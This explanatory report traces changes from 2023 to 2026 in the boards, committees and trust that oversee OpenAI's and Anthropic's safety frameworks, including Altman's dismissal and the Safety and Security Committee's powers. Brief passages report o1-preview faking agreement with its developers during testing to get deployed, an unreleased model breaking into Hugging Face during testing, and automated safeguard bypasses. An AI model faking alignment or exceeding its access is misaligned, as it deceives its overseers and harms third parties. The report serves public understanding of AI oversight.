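# Changes in the boards, committees and trustees that oversee AI safety policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

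## Who is supposed to approve or review an AI developer's safety policy?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each publish a policy on how they test new AI systems for dangerous abilities and what they do when they find them. Such a policy is usually called a safety framework. Anthropic issued its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, and Anthropic (2026) called the RSP a voluntary framework when announcing its third version. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European law.

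An AI developer that writes its own safety policy can also change it. The main check on this is a small number of people outside day-to-day management: directors, members of a board committee and, at Anthropic, trustees. Many of them have joined or left since 2023. Whether this turnover matters depends on what powers they had.

### What a safety framework promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, ties levels of AI ability to precautions in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. It covers only very large harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can run whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets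 by itself, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems with no human help. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For Critical models, it also promises safeguards during development, and says it will halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

That last promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. The company paused one kind of training for about two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over a safety concern. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. Under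 the framework, a staff committee advises on whether the new safeguards are good enough to carry on, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to having adequate safeguards in place before it trained or deployed a model, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, mainly requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

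### Why companies revise them

AI models sometimes advance beyond what a developer's safety policy was written to cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was Astra, and the other was that a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

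In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy, and the new version extended the interval to six months. In its running record of RSP versions, Anthropic (2026) says the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient would say the same, and an outsider comparing the two versions has no good way to tell. This is why it would help to have a reviewer who could ask to see the test results and refuse the change.

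Competition is a third reason, and the most contentious. Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite by arguing that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

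Many revisions are smaller than this, but a short revision can still be important. Anthropic described version 3.1, from April 2026, as mostly clarification. Version 3.2, four weeks later, was also short, but it gave Anthropic's trustees new powers over outside reviewers.

### Boards, committees and trusts

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, oversees their work and can dismiss them. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only ones with the right to sue them, so directors who want to keep their seats have good reason to put the shareholders' financial interests first.

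OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. When Anthropic introduced its trust, it acknowledged that the PBC form lets directors put the public first but gives the public no way to make them do so.

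OpenAI and Anthropic arrange this oversight differently. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds only about a quarter of the shares, but it appoints and removes every director of the business. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent but has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. In a trust, trustees hold property for a person or a purpose. This trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's board picked the original five.

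A board committee is a smaller group that handles one subject for the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 by making recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It is now a committee of the Foundation's board and has powers beyond making recommendations.

### Four different powers

Oversight of a safety policy can mean several things. A body may have to approve any change to the policy. Management may have to ask for the body's opinion but not follow it. The body may be able to block the release of a particular model, even if the policy allows it. Or it may choose the people who hold the other powers. As of November 2026, these powers were held as follows.

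| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to the framework | Chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision | Board |
| Be consulted on the change | Safety Advisory Group (staff) | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Block a model release | SSC may halt it; the board may reverse a decision to release | Board and Trust must both approve in one special case; otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
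| Choose the people | Foundation appoints and removes all directors of the business | Trust elects and removes four of seven directors; the founders control the vote on the other three |

The companies differ most in the top row. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, a proposed change goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are staff appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The procedure doesn't require the SSC or the board to vote before a new version takes effect. The SSC may demand information and review the decision, and the board may overturn it, but both have to act on their own initiative. The rule for OpenAI's legal-compliance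 document is a little firmer, since management must present material updates to the SSC, though only "for oversight".

The SSC has more power over releases. In an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) stated that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 went further. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the agreement lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The SSC can therefore influence OpenAI's practices without a vote on the framework.

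Anthropic's policy gives no outside body an equivalent general veto. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead, and they inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The exception in the table is that both the board and the Trust must approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the dangers other companies' AI already poses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also treats this as an exception. The board could presumably step in at other times, because it employs the chief executive. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, knew of no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

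Choosing directors is the slowest of these powers and possibly the strongest. Trustees cannot vote down a new version of the RSP, but the Trust can replace four of the seven directors who approved it. Directors who owe their seats to the trustees therefore have a reason to take their advice seriously, though how strong a reason depends on whether they believe the trustees would ever replace them. Frazier called the selection of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

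### Five tests of scrutiny

A body can have a power without using it. Scrutiny means review by people who have the authority, independence, expertise, information and time to change or reject a proposal. A change in membership can affect any of these five, and it often improves one while weakening another.

Authority is the right to issue a binding refusal. It usually belongs to the body and survives a change of members, but there are exceptions. For example, if a non-voting observer replaces a voting director, the board has one fewer person who can vote no.

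Reviewers are independent if they do not depend on the people or the profits under review. The SSC of May 2024 consisted of four directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff whose own departments it was to examine. Replacing Altman or any of the five staff with an outsider would have made the committee more independent.

The change might also have lowered the committee's expertise. The staff members included the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and few outsiders knew as much about OpenAI's models. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined a few weeks later. He added expertise in security, but much less in how to test a model for biological risks.

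A new member who knows which test results to ask for increases the information that reviewers see. When such a member leaves, the others rely more on what management sends them. OpenAI's committee can require reports, and since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has required the company to brief its trustees regularly. Neither arrangement can give reviewers information that the company itself doesn't have. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

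Time in post is the simplest of the five. New members need months to learn the subject and the company, so a departure lowers this score even when the successor is excellent. Frequent policy revisions make the problem worse. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a trustee who joined in June would have been there for only the last of them.

Outsiders can check some of these better than others. Charters and policies show who has authority, biographies give a fair idea of members' independence and expertise, and appointment dates show how long they have served. What members read and how hard they pressed are mostly not public. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", since companies need not publish much about it. A good score on paper is therefore stronger evidence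 that scrutiny was possible than that it took place.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, and OpenAI says Meta's helped shape its own criteria for which capabilities to track. In their 2025 editions, all three kept the decisions inside the company. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, Meta on its senior leadership, and xAI on staff it planned to designate as "risk owners". Those editions did not name the people involved, so an outsider can follow changes on the parent company's board but not among the people who review the framework. Any of the three may have changed its arrangements since.

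## How did OpenAI's board change after it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later OpenAI agreed to reinstate him, and by the end of the month three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

### The vote and the days after it

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, from outside the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

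Sutskever and the three outside directors voted Altman out. They also removed Brockman from the board, though they wanted him to stay as an employee. Brockman quit in protest, complaining that the board had not involved him in the decision.

The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its public notice was that the board had concluded Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its work. The notice contained no examples, so staff and investors had to choose sides without seeing any evidence.

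Microsoft and most OpenAI employees sided with Altman. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI $13 billion, said it would put Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president, in charge of a new research team. Fortune (2023) reported that about 700 employees then threatened to leave too. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 21 November, OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman.

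On 29 November Altman and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, announced the new "initial board" to staff. Taylor became its chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

Altman returned as chief executive but gave up his seat on the board, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

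### What Toner says Altman told the board

Toner said little in public until May 2024, when she gave her account on the podcast The TED AI Show, in the episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright.

She said that Altman had, on multiple occasions, given directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, which left the board with almost no way of knowing how well those processes worked or what needed to change. OpenAI did not publish its first safety framework until a month after the dismissal, so these internal processes were most of what there was to oversee.

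Toner's other examples vary in seriousness. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, but OpenAI staff had reportedly thought of it as a low-key research preview, and its underlying model had been available to developers for months. She also said Altman didn't tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, which is more serious if true. Toner said, too, that he lied to other directors in October 2023 to try to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper he disliked.

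That same month, according to Toner, two executives told directors that they could not trust Altman either, and sent screenshots as support. The four directors discussed the matter for several weeks. They told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he knew. Toner rejected the popular theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board (Fortune, 2024).

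Taylor replied for OpenAI that he was disappointed that Toner had returned to the subject. He pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation. Their request shows how little support the directors had among staff, but it isn't evidence about whether Altman misinformed the board.

Better evidence came in the spring of 2026, when several of those involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her account fits the kind of behaviour Toner described, and she was in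 a position to know. But it concerns what Altman told an executive, not what he told directors, and Murati now runs a rival AI company.

Other testimony suggests that the safety processes were weak, regardless of what Altman said about them. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the release of a version of GPT-4 in India before the internal safety board had reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to build reliable habits before its models became more powerful. In a deposition that Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge, Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

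KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk had claimed that OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

### The March 2024 review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly supported each side, in March 2024.

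WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. The directors had acted within their broad discretion and had believed that removing Altman would ease the company's management problems. But they had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

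WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Taylor cited this finding in his reply to Toner, and many people have since taken it to mean that the dispute had nothing to do with safety. The finding conflicts with Toner's account less than it first appears to. She complained that directors could not rely on the chief executive, their main source of information, and directors in that position can't judge whether a product is safe. She never said that a particular product had alarmed the board.

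The review warrants caution for two reasons. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and they concluded by recommending that the board endorse that settlement. OpenAI also did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the summary doesn't mention what Altman told directors about safety processes, so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked into it.

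Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. Three new directors joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart.

### Who has joined and left since

Paul Nakasone, the former National Security Agency chief, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, shortly after the board set up its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies how to make AI systems safe and robust, joined in August. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who leads the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, joined in January 2025.

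Two directors then left. Simo moved into OpenAI's management in 2025 to run its applications business. Summers resigned that November, after the release of his emails with the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither is known to have left over a disagreement about safety. By mid-2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors.

David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the US bank BNY, joined the board in July 2026. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then evaluated advanced models for the US government.

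The table shows the board's composition after each change. From October 2025, it covers the OpenAI Foundation's board, because the business now has a separate board with most of the same members.

| Date | Change | Directors | AI research or safety | Business, government or nonprofit | OpenAI executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 | Board before the dismissal | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
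| 17 November 2023 | Altman and Brockman removed | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 November 2023 | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley out; Taylor and Summers in | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| March 2024 | Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo in | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| June 2024 | Nakasone in | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| August 2024 | Kolter in | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| January 2025 | Ogunlesi in | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Mid-2026 | Simo and Summers gone | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
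| July 2026 | Vélez and Vince in | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Christiano in | 11 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Sutskever counts twice in each of the first two rows, as a researcher and as an executive. The AI column includes only people whose main work had been AI research or AI safety and policy, which is a judgement call. A broader definition could include McCauley, who had sat on the advisory board of a research centre for AI governance, or Brockman, an engineer who had helped build OpenAI's systems.

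By the stricter count, the board had no AI specialist for more than eight months, from late November 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework during that time, when the board had three members. In his message of 29 November, Taylor had promised directors with experience "from technology to safety to policy", but he added several people from business and government before the first safety researcher.

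The board is now nearly twice as large as it was before the dismissal, but it has the same number of AI specialists. When Ogunlesi joined, OpenAI listed AI safety among the board's areas of depth, though most of that expertise was Kolter's.

The board became more independent of the company. Half the directors worked for OpenAI before the dismissal, and now only Altman does. Sutskever probably knew more about OpenAI's models than any outsider could, but unlike Kolter and Christiano, he reported to Altman, whom he was supposed to oversee.

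### A stronger board or a more cautious one?

The rebuilt board looks like an improvement. WilmerHale criticized the old one largely over procedure, which experienced directors are good at. Seligman had been the top lawyer of a multinational company. Vince had been chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Directors like these would probably have gathered a fuller record, prepared a successor and spoken to Microsoft before dismissing a chief executive.

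In March 2024, the board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline addresses a weakness in the board's oversight. Toner said that the executives who came forward in October 2023 had not felt able to do so earlier. OpenAI has not shown how often people use the hotline or whether complaints about Altman reach the directors.

Another possibility is that directors learned not to confront Altman. Three of the four who voted to dismiss him lost their seats over it within two weeks. The important exception is D'Angelo, who is still on the board three years later.

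No shareholder or court removed the directors who lost their seats. They had the legal right to dismiss Altman and could have refused to go, but the company might then have lost nearly all its staff. Toner thought employees revolted because they had heard that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, because some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares, and because others feared retaliation if they opposed him. More experienced directors would face much the same threat of mass resignations. The financial pressure has probably grown, since employees, former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of the business after its restructuring in 2025.

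The old board might not have done better with more experience. WilmerHale faulted it for acting without notice, but Toner said that giving notice would have let Altman stop the vote. The published record doesn't show whether she was right. If she was, a board that followed better procedure might never have managed to dismiss him. If not, the secrecy was a serious mistake that the newer directors are less likely to repeat.

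In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointment of Vélez and Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public. That is a sensible reason to recruit bankers, but it has little to do with challenging management on safety.

Christiano's appointment is harder to reconcile with a board that wants to avoid conflict. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and as someone who takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the business's board. His appointment also helped OpenAI keep a promise from its restructuring that a second Foundation director would stay off the business's board, though it could have done that without choosing such a prominent safety researcher.

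Since 2023, no dispute between Altman and OpenAI's directors has become public on a similar scale. We can't tell from the public record whether directors settled disagreements with him in private or avoided having any.

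## Why did Altman leave the Safety and Security Committee, and what changed when he did?

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member, but he had left by mid-September. OpenAI said it wanted the committee to be independent, but declined to discuss Altman's exit specifically. At the same time, the committee got a new chair, lost the members who were OpenAI employees and gained new powers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of Altman's leaving.

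### The committee of May 2024

Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI. They led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control if they ever surpassed human intelligence. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic on the day OpenAI announced the committee. OpenAI also faced criticism for asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or else lose equity they had already earned. According to TIME, the company later said that it had never enforced these terms and would remove them.

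OpenAI mentioned none of this when it announced the committee. It said it had begun training its next major model and welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment".

Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also chaired the committee. The other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five members of staff joined them:

- Jakub Pachocki, who had just succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist
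- Aleksander Madry, whose preparedness team tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models
- John Schulman, who led the company's work on alignment
- Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems
- Matt Knight, who was in charge of security

Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI. SiliconANGLE reported complaints that a panel of insiders might provide little or no independent oversight, and Fortune (2024) predicted that Altman's role would attract scrutiny. OpenAI planned to consult outside experts who were not members, including the former US cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

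The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and further developing OpenAI's safety processes, then send recommendations to the full board. Altman was responsible for those processes as chief executive, helped to review them as a committee member, and could vote as a director on whether to accept the recommendations.

### What happened during the 90 days

Paul Nakasone joined the board on 13 June, and OpenAI (2024) described the SSC as his first priority. He had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. The announcement emphasized protecting OpenAI's supercomputers and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

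Zico Kolter joined the committee on 8 August, with less than three weeks of the review left. He had developed the first methods for training deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, according to OpenAI (2024). In 2023, his team had shown how to bypass language models' safeguards automatically. He was the only AI researcher on the committee who didn't work for OpenAI.

Meanwhile, two of the staff members changed jobs. OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning in July without announcing it, and Schulman left for Anthropic in August, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Other safety staff were leaving too. On 26 August, the day the 90 days ran out, Fortune (2024) published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that only about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most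 things. He attributed the departures to "people sort of individually giving up" rather than coordinated protest. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left, so his count is only a rough guide.

### Why Altman left

OpenAI published the five recommendations on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The first was to establish independent governance for safety and security. The SSC would become "an independent Board oversight committee", chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Kolter still chaired it in September 2026, although by then he was only an observer on the board of OpenAI's business.

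The post doesn't mention that Altman was leaving, but its new list omits him, Taylor and the staff. TIME reported that all of them were stepping down. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked about Altman's departure.

The obvious explanation for Altman's departure is that a committee can't be independent of management while the chief executive sits on it. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, and Engadget, in *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, both thought OpenAI was responding to concerns about conflicts of interest. They are probably right, but both were interpreting the same announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

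This explanation doesn't cover Taylor, who was not an OpenAI employee. OpenAI's post gives no reason, but perhaps the board wanted someone other than its own chair to lead a committee that reported to it.

Outside pressure may have played a part. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) reported that US senators and former employees had criticized Altman's place on the committee, although the senators' letter, as Tech.co describes it, urged OpenAI to keep its safety promises in general. OpenAI was also trying to raise money at a valuation of $150 billion, and TIME cited a Reuters report that the deal might depend on changing the company's corporate structure. The fundraising gave OpenAI good reason to make its oversight look credible, but nobody has produced direct evidence that this is why Altman left.

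Altman's view is also unknown. He sat on the committee that made the recommendation, so he may have supported it, opposed it or stayed out of the discussion.

### What the committee could do afterwards

| | May to September 2024 | From 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Taylor | Kolter |
| Other directors | Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman; Nakasone from June; Kolter from August | D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
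| OpenAI staff | Five at the start | None |
| Main role | Make recommendations to the full board | Oversee safety and security processes |
| Information | No published entitlement | Briefings on safety tests for major releases; reports on monitoring after release |
| Model releases | Recommendations only | May delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| Rules for launching models | Recommendations only | Approves a new launch framework |

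The committee's biggest gain was the power to delay a release, but the phrase "along with the full board" leaves it unclear whether the committee could do this alone or needed the other directors to agree. If it needed their agreement, Altman would have a vote, because he was still a director.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the following February, left the phrase out and attributed the authority to the SSC alone. The rules may have changed, or the update may just summarize them more briefly. Neither document explains who decides when a safety concern has been resolved, which matters a lot if management thinks it has and the committee doesn't.

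Under the September arrangements, the committee also did not have to sign off on each release. A launch could go ahead unless someone stopped it.

The SSC's only explicit right of approval covered an "integrated safety and security framework" that would define what a model had to achieve before launch. It is unclear from the post whether this meant a new edition of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document. The April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework gave the SSC oversight of management's decisions about safeguards, but no right to approve them.

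### Was it a better reviewer?

The committee's formal authority clearly grew, even on the narrower reading of its power to delay. It also became more independent, since none of the four remaining members worked for OpenAI.

Two of them did have business interests close to OpenAI's. Analytics India Magazine noted that D'Angelo's company runs Poe, a service that offers many developers' chatbots in one place. Poe presumably depends on access to OpenAI's models. Kolter was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety company that OpenAI lists among the organizations that attacked its o1 models to look for weaknesses. Neither man's position depended on Altman as a staff member's did. But if Kolter reviewed the results of those tests, he was reviewing work done partly by a company he advised.

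The committee lost expertise, because the people who had run OpenAI's safety work could now only advise it. Kolter knew a great deal about how safeguards fail, but he had not helped to build the company's models. The other members were a technology executive, a lawyer and a general.

The loss was smaller than it looks from the list of names, because much of it would have happened anyway. Schulman had already left OpenAI, Madry had changed jobs, and Weng left in November. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar roles. OpenAI could have given the vacant seats to successors, but they too would have needed time to learn the work.

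It is harder to judge whether the committee became better informed. It was promised regular reports, but under the new arrangements the company's leadership, which had an interest in launching on time, would brief it on test results. Managers may also be less frank with outsiders than with colleagues. Helen Toner had complained that the old board could not rely on what Altman told it about safety processes. Kolter's committee had one protection against incomplete briefings, which was OpenAI's promise of regular contact with the safety and security teams. Directors could ask the people who ran the tests whether a briefing had left something out, provided that those people felt free to speak.

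Having staff on the committee had not guaranteed good information either. Madry, Weng and the others reported to the company's leadership and might have hesitated to contradict Altman in front of the board. Even employees sometimes struggled to understand OpenAI's safety procedures. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

Among the committee's members, D'Angelo had been an OpenAI director since 2018, Seligman for six months and Nakasone for three. Kolter had been a director for less than six weeks when OpenAI named him chair, and he also ran a university department.

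### The review of o1

The committee's best-documented work in 2024 was its review of o1, a family of models that OpenAI trained to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September, and its launch post that day mentioned "board-level review processes, including by our Safety & Security Committee". Four days later, the company added that the committee had examined the criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the safety tests.

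heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reported that the new committee's members had reviewed o1 before its release. That seems to be true, but Altman was probably still a member at the time. OpenAI announced the new membership only after the launch, and wrote that the SSC "will become" independent. The review is therefore evidence about how the old committee worked, and tells us little about the new one.

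OpenAI (2024) reported that its Safety Advisory Group had rated o1-preview as medium risk overall, the highest rating at which the rules then allowed a release. The group rated the model medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and for its ability to act autonomously.

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, received o1-preview on 3 September and had until the 9th, three days before the launch, to test it. In METR's tests of autonomous work, o1-preview did no better than the best model already on the market. But METR could not confidently say how capable o1-preview might be, partly because small changes to the software around it had improved its results substantially.

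Another evaluator, Apollo Research, put o1-preview in artificial situations where its assigned goal conflicted with what its developers wanted. The model sometimes faked agreement with the developers during testing so that they would deploy it. Apollo didn't believe o1-preview could cause a catastrophe this way, but said its tests couldn't definitively rule that out. It recommended basic monitoring for such behaviour when models act on their own in high-stakes settings, both to understand the risk from current models and to prepare for more capable ones.

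A careful reviewer might have asked for METR to have another two weeks, or might have decided that a medium rating was right and that waiting would add little. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say what the committee asked, how long it spent on the review or whether any member wanted a delay. Since the launch went ahead, either nobody insisted on a delay or management dealt with the concerns in time.

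The full version of o1 came out on 5 December, when the new committee was in place. OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that it had run its preparedness tests and outside red teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its flaws, on a near-final version rather than the released one. The company argued that the later changes were small, mostly better formatting and instruction-following, so the earlier results still applied. The blogger Zvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, called this unacceptable for a model that advanced the state of the art. An independent committee could have asked for fresh tests before the release. It is not publicly known whether Kolter's committee considered doing so.

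### Can directors be independent?

Tech.co objected to OpenAI calling the committee independent, because all its members already sat on the company's board. They shared responsibility for OpenAI's success and worked with Altman on the board's other business.

But board committees are normally made up of the company's own directors. US stock exchanges, for example, require a listed company's audit committee to consist of directors who are independent of management, but these directors still sit on the company's board. Directors also have legal powers that outsiders lack. heise compared the SSC with Meta's Oversight Board, a separate body that Meta set up after public criticism. Such a body is further removed from management, but it can bind the company only as far as the company has agreed.

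An audit committee can also rely on outside auditors, whom the law requires the company to have, and on penalties for false accounts. The SSC had no equivalent for safety tests in 2024, and OpenAI chose which outsiders examined its models.

Toner and Tasha McCauley made a related argument in The Economist in May 2024, a few days before OpenAI announced the committee. They had been independent directors with full voting rights, and they concluded that no board could reliably withstand the pressure of profit. "Without external oversight," they wrote, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". They were not neutral, having lost their seats in the dispute with Altman, but they were describing something they had tried to do. Altman had previously called for regulation, but in 2024 OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have made safety protocols compulsory. More than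 30 of its current and former employees publicly supported the bill.

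## What did the 2025 restructuring and the 2026 appointment do to the committee?

In October 2025 the Safety and Security Committee came under a limited form of the outside oversight that Toner and McCauley had called for. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business to raise money more easily, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Both made the committee's powers one of their conditions.

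### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorney general of each state protects the public's interest in such organizations. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business.

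The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum dated 27 October with OpenAI, and Jennings announced similar commitments the next day. The table shows the committee's position before and after.

| | From September 2024 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | May delay one, possibly only with the full board | May require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds |
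| Other safety decisions | Approves a new launch framework | Has an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security |
| Chair | Votes on OpenAI's board | Votes on the Foundation's board, observes the business's board |
| Information | Briefings on safety tests and monitoring | Also, through the chair, whatever the business's board regularly receives |
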